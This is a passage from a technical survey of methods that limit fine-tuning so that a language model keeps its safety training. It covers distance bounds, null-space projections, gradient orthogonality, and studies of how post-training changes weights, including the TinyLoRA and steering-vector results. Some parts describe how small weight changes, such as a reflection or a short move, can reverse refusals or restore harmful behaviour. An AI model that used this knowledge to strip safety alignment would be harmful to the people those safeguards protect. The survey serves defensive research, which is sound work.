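Gₛ(θ) ≤ Gₛ(θₛ) + Lₛε.

Here Lₛ is a local Lipschitz constant, the most that the average log-probability of the safe answers can change per unit of distance among models within ε of θₛ. The proof is a single step, since by this definition a move of length ε from θₛ changes the average by at most Lₛε. The usefulness of the bound therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that Lₛ is small enough.

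One strength of the bound is that it covers every model within the distance, including one whose weights an attacker chose by hand. Chen and colleagues state it for the solution of a particular fine-tuning problem, but their proof doesn't use that assumption.

A companion theorem concerns capability. Let G_f be the same kind of gap on the new task, g the length of the task loss's gradient at θₛ, and K a bound on the curvature of the task loss. The best model within the distance then satisfies

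G_f(θ) ≤ G_f(θₛ) − g²/(2K).

The proof compares the best permitted model with the model reached by one gradient step of length g/K. The best permitted model must do at least as well, provided the step fits within the limit ε. The theorem therefore also needs ε ≥ g/K, a condition missing from its statement. For a smaller ε, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only εg − Kε²/2.

With an invented starting safety gap of 0.1 and invented values of Lₛ = 2, g = 3 and K = 10, setting ε = 0.5 guarantees a safety gap of at most 1.1 and a task loss improvement of at least 0.45. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduces the maximum safety gap to 0.3 but also reduces the guaranteed improvement to 0.25, although the formula as published would still give 0.45.

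In the second case the safety gap rises by at most 0.2, but the effect depends on how that rise is spread across prompts. If it is even, a typical safe answer keeps about 82% of its probability. If it all falls on one prompt in a thousand, the log-probability of the safe answer there can drop by 200, and the model will practically never give it.

The capability theorem guarantees that a user can still teach the model something. Guarding against dangerous capabilities instead takes an upper limit on how much the model can learn, which would require a Lipschitz constant for the dangerous task.

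### Can anyone measure the constant?

Chen and colleagues don't estimate Lₛ. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset that stood in for safety data, and then fine-tuned it on other tasks with a penalty on distance. A heavier penalty led to a smaller gap on Orca. This result is consistent with the theorem, but also with almost any theory in which larger changes do more damage. The experiment also doesn't test refusals.

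Sampling can only underestimate the constant Lₛ, because Lₛ is a maximum and the sample may miss the worst model. The same problem arises in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) for a related constant, which measures sensitivity to changes in the input. The paper samples models around the starting weights because checking all of them isn't feasible.

Random samples are especially misleading in high dimensions. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the "safety basin", a region around a model in which changes to the weights leave it safe, and probed it with random changes. The formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) also uses random directions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B changed the wording of the model's answers to a harmful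 request, but every noisy copy still refused. With about 7 billion weights, noise of this size moves the model a distance of roughly 840, whereas a distance of 1 was enough to restore harmful behaviour in the *Safety Anchor* test described earlier.

This comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but the result is what we would expect from geometry. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along any particular direction. If safety depends on a few directions, random noise barely moves the weights along them.

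Provable upper bounds on how much a transformer's output can change, relative to a change in its input, can be extremely large. They are usually calculated by multiplying together a bound for each layer, and *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) notes that for transformers this product grows with depth. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limited the weight matrices of a 145-million-parameter transformer during training to keep the product down. When the limits were loose enough for the model to match an ordinary model's performance, the bound was 10²⁶⁴.

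That figure is for changes to the input. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) also uses products of norms to derive constants for changes to the weights, but for transformers that decode noisy signals. If Lₛ were near 10²⁶⁴, a useful ε would be too small to change any weight at ordinary numerical precision. Exact constants would avoid this looseness, but computing them for a full language model still takes too much computation to be practical, according to *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026).

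### An adapter with a built-in limit

Enforcing a distance is much easier than finding out which distance is safe. Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, describe a variant of LoRA whose update is

ΔW = (λ‖W‖/r) × the sum of bᵢaᵢᵀ/(‖bᵢ‖‖aᵢ‖) over r terms.

The size ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each of the r terms in the update's sum has size 1, so the sum has size at most r and the update has size at most λ‖W‖. This bound holds for any learning rate and any length of training. Bini and colleagues wanted to make training less sensitive to the learning rate, and they make no claim about safety.

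In the published method, λ is learned during training, so the update has no fixed limit in theory. Bini and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the weights did not diverge in practice. A company that wanted to use the method as a safety limit would have to fix λ. It would also have to account for the limit being centred slightly off the original model. The adapter can't start at zero, because a zero vector can't be normalised, so the method subtracts a copy of the random initial adapter from W. The total change is then the difference between two adapters and can be as large as 2λ‖W‖.

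Limiting the size of an update also doesn't restrict its direction. ETHER, which DeLoRA builds on, multiplies W by I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a trained unit vector. This factor is always at a distance of exactly 2 from the identity matrix. The reflection that reversed refusals in the previous section's example has the same form.

### Holding recorded activations fixed

Instead of limiting the size of the update, one can require that it do nothing on certain inputs. Let the columns of X be the activations that a layer receives while the model reads a set of harmful prompts, and suppose that ΔWX = 0. Then

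(W + ΔW)X = WX + ΔWX
= WX,

so the layer's output on those prompts is exactly the same as before.

To enforce the condition, one builds a matrix P that projects onto the null space, which contains all the directions perpendicular to every column of X. The update is then ΔW = MP. Since PX = 0, the condition holds for every M, however large it is and however it was trained. *AlphaEdit* (2024) uses this idea to change individual facts in a language model without disturbing others. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to harmful prompts in a method called GuardSpace. *SaLoRA* (2025) instead constrains the output side, so that the adapter adds nothing along chosen safety directions.

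The guarantee does not extend to unrecorded prompts. Suppose a layer has three inputs and the recorded activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first two columns of ΔW must then be zero, but the third column, c, can take any value. If a new harmful prompt produces (1, 1, 0.1), the output changes by 0.1c, which can be arbitrarily large even though the new activation is close to the span of the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to generalise if the recorded prompts cover enough kinds of malicious request, but this doesn't follow from the algebra.

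Recording more prompts improves coverage but leaves less room for training. If a layer has 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent activations leave no null space. Every token supplies an activation, so a few hundred prompts can be enough to reach that limit. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the recorded activations in model editing usually do span the whole space. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating singular values below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero.

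PX is then small but not zero, and the size of M matters again. Liu and colleagues found that over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the unintended change on the protected knowledge kept growing and often exceeded that of an editing method with no projection. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened refusals, though the projection in these experiments protected general knowledge and not refusals specifically.

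The two-line derivation covers a single layer and assumes that the layer's input stays the same. If every trained matrix uses an exact projection, this assumption holds for the recorded prompts, because the first layer's output is unchanged, so the second layer receives its recorded input, and so on through the model. But if an earlier layer has a freely trained bias or a slightly inexact projection, a later layer receives x + δ instead of x. The later layer's update then adds ΔWδ to its output, which need not be zero.

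Even a perfect projection preserves the model's behavior only on the recorded text. If X contains activations from the prompts alone, the probabilities for the first token of the answer can't change. But each answer token then produces new activations, and the update can affect the model's output on those. Adding a sentence before a recorded request also changes the request's activations, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones.

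### Moving at right angles to the safety gradient

A third approach works with a safety loss ℓ(θ), such as the average loss on a set of refusals. For a training step Δ, a Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(θ + Δ) = ℓ(θ) + ∇ℓ·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. If the step is orthogonal to the gradient ∇ℓ, the term ∇ℓ·Δ is zero. What remains is about ½κs² for a step of length s in a direction with curvature κ.

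This remainder builds up more slowly when the gradient is recomputed more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model takes 1,000 steps of length 0.001 and the curvature is at most 100. If each step is orthogonal to a freshly computed gradient, it adds at most 0.00005, so the total is at most about 0.05. If the gradient is computed only once and all the steps go in the same direction, the model travels a distance of 1 and the loss can rise by 50. In general, n steps of length s add up to order ns² in the first case and (ns)² in the second. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove an error of order nη², where η is the learning rate, for a similar first-order estimate in *GradShield*, a method for filtering fine-tuning data.

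Requiring updates to be orthogonal to a safety gradient computed only once is least useful for a model that is already well aligned. At a minimum of the safety loss, that gradient is zero, so every update is orthogonal to it and the constraint rules nothing out.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, protecting general abilities during safety training, and tests the effect of refreshing the projections. Safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 3.33% to 1.57%. The model scored 3.35% with projections refreshed every five steps, but 1.50% with projections that were never refreshed. The pattern didn't hold on every test, as the unrefreshed version did better on MMLU, a broad exam. Sun and colleagues warn that their argument is local and gives no global guarantee.

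Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe another way for orthogonality to break down. They define the sensitive directions by curvature, as those in which small weight changes alter the model's safe answers most. After a short training time t, gradient descent on the new task has moved the weights by

−tg + (t²/2)Jg + …

where g is now the task gradient itself and J is the matrix of its derivatives. Even if g has no component in a sensitive direction, Jg can have one.

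Suppose, for example, that the task loss is x + xy, the safety loss is 50y², and training starts at x = y = 0. The task gradient is initially (1, 0), at right angles to the sensitive direction y. As training lowers x, however, the gradient turns, and y grows as t²/2, where t is training time. The safety loss then grows as 12.5t⁴, from about 0.001 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.3 at t = 0.4. Springer and colleagues prove that safety loss grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training whenever the task's curvature pushes strongly enough towards the sensitive directions.

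They conclude that projection-based methods address only a snapshot. This goes further than the theorem, which covers ordinary gradient descent that starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions. In the example, a method that removed the y component from every step would keep y at zero. The projection would fail only if the sensitive directions moved. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides some evidence that they do, reporting that harmless fine-tuning concentrates the safety-related curvature in the late feed-forward layers.

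Nobody can yet check the theorem's main condition directly in a large model, because the curvature term takes too much computation. Springer and colleagues instead measured how far finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions in two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. With full fine-tuning, the overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. A more recent method, *ASCENT* (2026), still has only a first-order guarantee. It leaves the part of an update outside its safety subspace unchanged, so any second-order harm from that part remains.

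### From measured safety to all prompts

| Restriction | Quantity it bounds | Where the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at most ε | Average log-probability of the intended safe answers | Every model within ε, if someone knows Lₛ |
| Null space | Output of a layer | Recorded activations that reach the layer unchanged |
| Gradient orthogonality | Loss on chosen safety examples, to first order | Small steps with a fresh gradient |

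The safety property defined earlier requires a limit on harm for any prompt an attacker picks. Restating the distance theorem for the worst prompt instead of the average would hardly change the proof, but Lₛ would then have to hold for every prompt as well as every nearby model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of length 20 alone.

Extending the other two restrictions to protect every prompt exactly would probably leave little or nothing for fine-tuning to change. Each independent activation removes one input direction from the null space, and each prompt that adds an independent safety gradient removes one direction from the permitted steps.

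## Measurements of what ordinary post-training changes in the weights

The theorems don't establish which of the possible weight changes training makes in practice. Post-training turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, and the developers of many models have published the weights from before and after it, so anyone can subtract one set from the other. If the differences are close to rotations, a rotation-only limit would have allowed them, while a magnitude-only limit would have been enough if they are mostly changes of strength.

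Most of the models below were trained with one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### The distance from a rotation

A trained matrix W is practically never an exact rotation of the original W₀, so we need a measure of how close it comes. Zhu and colleagues prove in *ISO* that the distance from W to the nearest matrix with the original spectrum is

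√((σ₁ − s₁)² + (σ₂ − s₂)² + …),

where the σᵢ are the strengths after training and the sᵢ are the strengths before. Every matrix Z with the old spectrum has the same size as W₀, so the closest Z is the one with the largest inner product with W. By a classical inequality of von Neumann's, that inner product is at most σ₁s₁ + σ₂s₂ + …, and keeping the new directions while restoring the old strengths attains it.

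Dividing this distance by the size of the update gives the residual, the fraction of the update that no two-sided rotation can reproduce. For example, if the strengths change from 5, 3 and 1 to 5.1, 2.9 and 1, the distance is about 0.14, so an update of size 2 has a residual of about 7%.

Zhu and colleagues measured two successive training stages of one small model. DeepSeek first distilled its much larger R1 model into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using SFT on R1's answers to turn it into a reasoning model. Nvidia then trained the result with RLVR for more than 3,000 updates. The mean residual was about 32% for the SFT stage and 2% for the RLVR stage, or roughly 10% and 0.04% in squared size. Zhu and colleagues also checked the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model every 10 updates during a separate RLVR run, up to update 190, and the residual stayed near 1.6%.

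It would be easy to conclude that RLVR prefers rotations, but a random update would give about the same number. To first order, the changes in the strengths are the diagonal entries of P = UᵀΔWV, the update in the original matrix's coordinates. A random update to a d × d matrix puts only about 1/d of its squared size there, as the count of dimensions suggested, so the residual is about 1/√d. The square matrices in the 1.5-billion-parameter model have d = 1,536, which gives 2.6%. With d = 4,096 it would be 1.6%. (For a rectangular matrix, d is the longer side.)

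Zhu and colleagues make the same comparison by dividing the measured diagonal share of the squared size by the share expected at random. A ratio well below 1 would indicate a preference for keeping the spectrum. The average ratios for the different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for the RLVR step and from 89 to 1,364 for the SFT step. Because the two steps started from different weights, they also compared two 14-billion-parameter models with a common origin. The overall averages were 1.9 for RLVR and 873 for distillation by SFT.

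This undercuts an earlier explanation. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR keeps weight changes small because it changes the model's output probabilities only slightly at each step. They argued that the geometry of the pre-trained model then steers those changes into directions that preserve the spectrum. The first claim may well be right. But their inequalities for the spectrum show only that no strength can change by more than the size of the update, which is true of a small update in any direction. *ISO*, which has the same lead author, no longer treats the stable spectrum as evidence of a strong preference.

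The 1/√d figure applies only to small updates. A random update whose size is a fraction r of the weights makes the whole matrix slightly larger, and this alone produces a residual of about r/2. Qi and colleagues put r at 0.19 for the same distillation step, so even a random update of that size would leave a residual of nearly 10%. This effect doesn't explain the 32%, because random updates make the strengths grow on average, while distillation made them shrink.

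### Training with the strengths fixed

Even a small residual could matter if the new abilities depended on it. Zhu and colleagues tested this in the 1.5-billion-parameter model by keeping the directions U and V that RLVR had produced and restoring the original strengths. The model kept most of its gains. When they instead combined the RLVR strengths with the original directions, performance barely changed.

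They then ran RLVR with the strengths fixed from the start. Their method trains U and V and makes them orthogonal again after every step, so the weights stay in the rotation-only class. The scores below are percent accuracies, averaged over either five mathematics benchmarks or two versions of a coding benchmark.

| Starting model and task | Before | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with fixed spectrum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
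| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | 13.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 15.6 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, coding | 17.3 | 24.8 | 25.6 |

These figures are corrected, because an earlier version of the experiment accidentally gave the fixed-spectrum method an extra learning-rate adjustment. The small lead over ordinary training probably comes more from the optimiser than from the restriction. Pion, another optimiser that preserves the spectrum, finished 2.2 points lower on the 4-billion-parameter model, slightly behind ordinary training. Either way, fixing the spectrum didn't stop the models from learning. When Zhu and colleagues let the strengths of the smallest model train as well, it reached 29.6 instead of 29.4, and the strengths moved by only 0.0065%.

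Training the strengths alone, with all directions frozen, gave only limited improvement on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is the most direct test of a magnitude-only limit, but it covers one model and one training recipe. A different recipe might do considerably better, as with the networks in which only the normalisation layers were trainable.

*ISO* also reports a result on frozen directions, from a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text and was trained with RL for spatial reasoning and then for robot manipulation. For each matrix, Zhu and colleagues kept the strongest 90% of the directions and looked for the closest approximation to the trained version under several restrictions.

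| What stays as it was | Median share of the change left unexplained |
|---|---:|
| Input and output subspaces | 87% |
| Output subspace only | 45% |
| Input subspace only | 42% |
| Strengths only | 1.8% |

In the first three rows, everything else could change, including the strengths. A one-sided rotation RW keeps the input subspace and the strengths, so by this measure it would have left out at least 42% of the change, while a two-sided rotation would have left out almost none.

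I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

Truncation may inflate them, because when two directions have nearly equal strength, a tiny update can move one above the 90% cut-off and the other below it. If all directions were kept, the first restriction would place no limit on a square matrix.

### Taking updates apart

Qi and colleagues covered many more models in *GRRR*, including many trained by SFT. They collected 12 chains of published models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which each model comes from the one before it or from a shared base. They split every update into the diagonal part of P, the off-diagonal part and, for matrices that aren't square, whatever lies outside the original directions. The parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole update. Qi and colleagues could then add any combination of the parts to the original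 weights and test the resulting model on five mathematics benchmarks.

In 25 of the 28 training steps they tested, the full update had raised the average score by at least one point. Without the diagonal part, 24 of those 25 models stayed within 4.3 points of the full score. The exception was the R1 distillation described above, which lost 20.3 points. Some examples:

| Training step | Diagonal share of squared size | Before | After | Diagonal part only | Without diagonal part |
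|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiMo-7B, SFT | 0.5% | 9.6 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 66.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SFT | 0.3% | 7.3 | 61.1 | 2.8 | 62.0 |
| MiMo-7B, RL from base | 0.2% | 9.6 | 49.7 | 10.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 14.9% | 21.2 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1 distillation | 20.4% | 31.3 | 49.2 | 6.4 | 28.9 |

A margin of 4.3 points is wide when the gain is small. One RL run raised the score from 35.8 to 42.1, and removing the diagonal part lowered it to 38.6. That 3.5-point drop is within the margin, but it is more than half of the gain. Differences this small are probably partly noise.

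Most of the 24 cases are also weak evidence on whether strengths matter less than directions, because there was hardly any diagonal part to remove. Only the last two rows of the table have a large one. For these, Qi and colleagues removed a random piece of the update of equal size as a control. In Klear-Reasoner, the random removal lowered the score by 15.2 points and the diagonal removal by only 4.3. In the R1 distillation, the random removal lowered it by 5.0 points and the diagonal removal by 20.3, so the two cases support opposite conclusions. The small diagonal parts in the other cases do show, however, that most post-training barely used what a rotation limit would forbid.

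The off-diagonal "rotation" is an additive remixing, so it can differ from a true rotation when the update is large. For example, adding a single off-diagonal entry of 1 to a diagonal matrix with strengths 2 and 1 gives the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The diagonal of P is zero, yet the strengths change to about 2.29 and 0.87. In general, if the off-diagonal part of the update has size r relative to the original matrix, adding it alone multiplies the matrix's size by √(1 + r²), whereas a true rotation would leave the size unchanged.

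This hardly matters for RL, because most of the RL updates had a relative size below 1%. The growth is then less than 0.005%, and removing the diagonal part comes very close to testing a rotation. The OLMo-3 SFT update was about 25% of the size of the weights, which makes the growth about 3%, so the experiment doesn't quite show that a rotation could have produced the same model.

### Why studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning

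*The Path Not Taken* reports that SFT distorts the spectrum while RLVR preserves it. Qi and colleagues conclude that both methods leave it almost unchanged. Different models can't fully explain this disagreement, because Qi and colleagues also analysed Klear-Reasoner, the main SFT example in *The Path Not Taken*.

Much of the disagreement comes from the metric. *The Path Not Taken* divides the change in the list of strengths by the size of the original list. Qi and colleagues rely mainly on the cosine of the angle between the old and new lists, which was 0.99993 for Klear-Reasoner. If every strength shrank by 8%, the first measure would be 0.08 and the cosine would still be exactly 1. Something like this seems to have happened in Klear-Reasoner, where the overall scale of the strengths changed but their relative sizes stayed almost the same. The largest change in any strength averaged 8.6%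 of the matrix's top strength. Qi and colleagues note that large diagonal changes are close to a uniform rescaling, and they cite He and Cao for a similar finding.

The size of the update also matters. Across the SFT runs in *GRRR*, the largest change in strength rose from 0.04% of the top strength, when the update was 0.6% of the size of the weights, to 8.6%, when the update was 29%. This fits the results in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, where Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a card game with a low learning rate and found the strengths almost unchanged after both SFT and RL. When they forced the directions from SFT onto the RL-trained models, the Llama model's accuracy under altered card rules fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, while the Qwen model's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%. Their paper is an unfinished draft, so it adds only modest support.

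Training strength doesn't fully explain the diagonal share either. The MiMo SFT and the R1 distillation both changed the weights by about 19%, but the diagonal share was 0.5% in one and 20.4% in the other. Weight decay may cause this difference. It is a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which produces a purely diagonal change. None of these papers tests whether weight decay is the cause.

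The similarity between SFT and RL updates in one *GRRR* result is probably an artefact of measuring from the wrong starting model. Two 14-billion-parameter models, one trained by each method on the same data, had off-diagonal updates with a cosine of 0.98, which seems to show that the methods make the same changes. But Qi and colleagues measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, while *The Path Not Taken* gives the models' starting point as Qwen3-14B-Base, the base model from which Qwen3-14B was post-trained. Measuring from the wrong one would add the same large difference to both updates and make them look nearly identical. It would also explain why this RL update appears to be 8% of the size of the weights, when most others are below 1%.

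### What each limit would have blocked

A two-sided rotation limit would have allowed most of the gains in these studies. The evidence is direct for RLVR, where models trained under the limit did as well as models trained without it. This result is less surprising because the limit removes only about 0.02% of the dimensions of a large square matrix. The evidence for ordinary SFT is indirect but supports the same conclusion.

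The main open question is whether heavy distillation would work under a rotation-only limit. Removing the diagonal part from the finished R1 distillation left the model worse than before training, but a run restricted to rotations from the start might have found another solution. The limit would also be easy to get around if the normalisation layers stayed trainable. Their scales act just before many of the weight matrices, so shrinking the scales by 8% has the same effect as shrinking those matrices by 8%.

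Limiting fine-tuning to magnitude changes would have removed most of the gains. In the MiMo and OLMo-3 examples, the diagonal part alone recovered almost nothing. There were exceptions. In one SFT run, the diagonal part alone raised the score from 35.8 to 41.9, although the full update slightly lowered it. An ablation also shows only where ordinary training changed the weights, and restricted training may change them elsewhere.

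Freezing the principal weights to protect the model would have done much less, leaving RLVR almost unhindered. *The Path Not Taken* defines these weights as the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. RLVR learned more slowly when it could train only these weights than under any other choice tested. It closely followed ordinary training when it could train only the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, about 70% of the total.

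The location of an update may not reveal much about what the model learned. Five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, the overlap between two runs averaged about 0.58, where 1 means identical sets and about 0.43 is expected by chance. RLVR also left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, partly because the models store numbers at low precision and very small changes are lost to rounding. A higher learning rate removed most of this apparent sparsity.

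The behavioural tests described here all scored mathematics, coding or the card game. *GRRR* includes several general-purpose assistants, but Qi and colleagues tested those on mathematics too. *The Path Not Taken* examined two models trained on human preferences, which is closer to training a disposition, and found that their spectra were nearly identical to those from before the training. That suggests a rotation limit would have allowed those changes as well, although the paper didn't test how the models' behaviour depended on them.

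The R1 distillation is weak evidence that strengths can affect dispositions. Without the diagonal part of its update, the model often kept reconsidering its answer and never finished, and the average number of "Wait"s per answer rose from 46 to 172. A limit that stops a model from learning mathematics could still let training change such habits.

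## How small an update can raise a model's abilities

Ordinary post-training changes a large share of a model's weights. To find out how much of that change is necessary, several groups have shrunk the update until training stopped helping. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training still helped when the update consisted of only a handful of numbers.

### From LoRA to one shared number

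LoRA has a minimum size, because even at rank 1 every adapted matrix needs one full-length vector for its inputs and another for its outputs. LoRA-XS avoids this cost by borrowing the directions from the original matrix. It takes the r strongest terms of W's singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, and trains only an r × r matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At r = 1, this requires one number per matrix. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, so the total is still 560 numbers.

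TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced in February 2026, builds R out of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix, and training adjusts only the u numbers in v. Many weight matrices can share the same v, and if all of them do, the whole update can have as few as one trained number. The main experiments use r = 2, so each weight matrix changes only within its two strongest input and output directions.

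Training that adjusts only one parameter can only move the model forwards or backwards along a single random line through the space of weights. Unless the model is already at the best point on that line, some step along it will help. A gain from one parameter is therefore not surprising, but the gains from slightly more than one are surprisingly large.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best.

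| Trained parameters | Accuracy with RL | Accuracy with SFT |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter with RL gained about 4 points, while SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. The paper describes SFT at the smallest sizes as barely better than no training. That is a little unfair, since SFT gained 7 points with 13 parameters, almost half of what RL gained. The difference is clearer in the step from 13 to 120 parameters, which added 4 points for RL and only one for SFT.

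In a second setup, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME24 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
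| AMC23 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40, so a few lucky answers can change those scores a lot.

Before fine-tuning, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in this setup and 76% in the first. Measured from 88.2%, the gain from training 13 parameters is 3.6 points instead of 15, and full fine-tuning does no better. The 88.2% baseline comes from an earlier study that used its own prompt format. Since the two baselines differ by 12 points, much of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to answer in the format the first test required.

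The number of parameters needed also depends on the model. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, 16 parameters gave only 29% of the full gain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics got 29% from 196 parameters and 70% from 392. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer parameters to come close to their best performance, so a fixed cap on update size may restrict larger models less.

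An outside group has since used TinyLoRA without gradients. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,098 training runs on ten models from four families. The method tries values for the few trained numbers, counts how many problems the resulting model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next values. With up to four parameters, it matched or beat GRPO. One goal was accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. On that measure, the search passed GRPO's final score after about 2,000 generated answers, on average across the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, while GRPO used 101,000. Two thousand right-or-wrong marks contain at most 250 bytes of information, so very little of the improvement can have come from the training data.

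### Adding a vector instead of changing a matrix

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations, the same for every input. Training one per layer is a bias-only update because the weight matrices don't change. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this with RL for four models in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

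| Model | GSM8K before | With vectors | With full RL | Share of full gain, GSM8K | Share of full gain, MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% | 92% |

The near-zero baselines probably understate the models' arithmetic ability. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, which a model without instruction tuning may not do. A vector that only got the model to box its answers would then appear to improve its arithmetic.

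The vectors fell clearly short in some cases, by 6 to 7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Rank-4 LoRA closed most of these gaps. Unlike a steering vector, a LoRA update can depend on the input, which seems to help on some problems.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), looks at what such vectors do inside two models. In both, the vectors produced at least 95% of full RL's gain in average score on six harder benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full RL, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4%.

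All of those scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 21.5% without any training. Greedy decoding alone therefore produced about a third of Qwen's gain from full RL and two-thirds of Llama's.

The researchers then trained vectors one layer at a time. In Qwen, a vector at the last layer alone gave about half of the full gain. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt, without any training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

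One layer earlier, the vector worked mostly through the feed-forward part of the final block and hardly changed what the model attended to. In Qwen it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. It also favoured symbols that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. In the 2025 study, Sinii and colleagues had already found connectives such as "because" and "therefore" near the late-layer vectors. That is weaker evidence, because the method compares a vector with a list of words and ignores what later layers do to it. The same method linked an early layer to the names of people and places.

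Vectors trained on one model also worked in related models. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Llama, the figure was 74%. This suggests that the useful directions existed before instruction tuning and survived it. Transfer was not reliable, though, as vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

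### Skill, format or memory

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only has to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. The results for "To" and for greedy decoding fit this explanation well.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, reached a similar view from experiments with ordinary LoRA. They applied RL to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the model described earlier. Their best model averaged 50.6% over six benchmarks, up from 41.2%, and cost about $9 to train. A model that others had trained on the same data without LoRA scored 41.6%, but the comparison favours LoRA because the Tina scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. The effect of rank is more informative. Models with ranks from 4 to 64 all scored between 47.0% and 48.9%, with rank 64 the lowest, so capacity evidently did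 not limit them.

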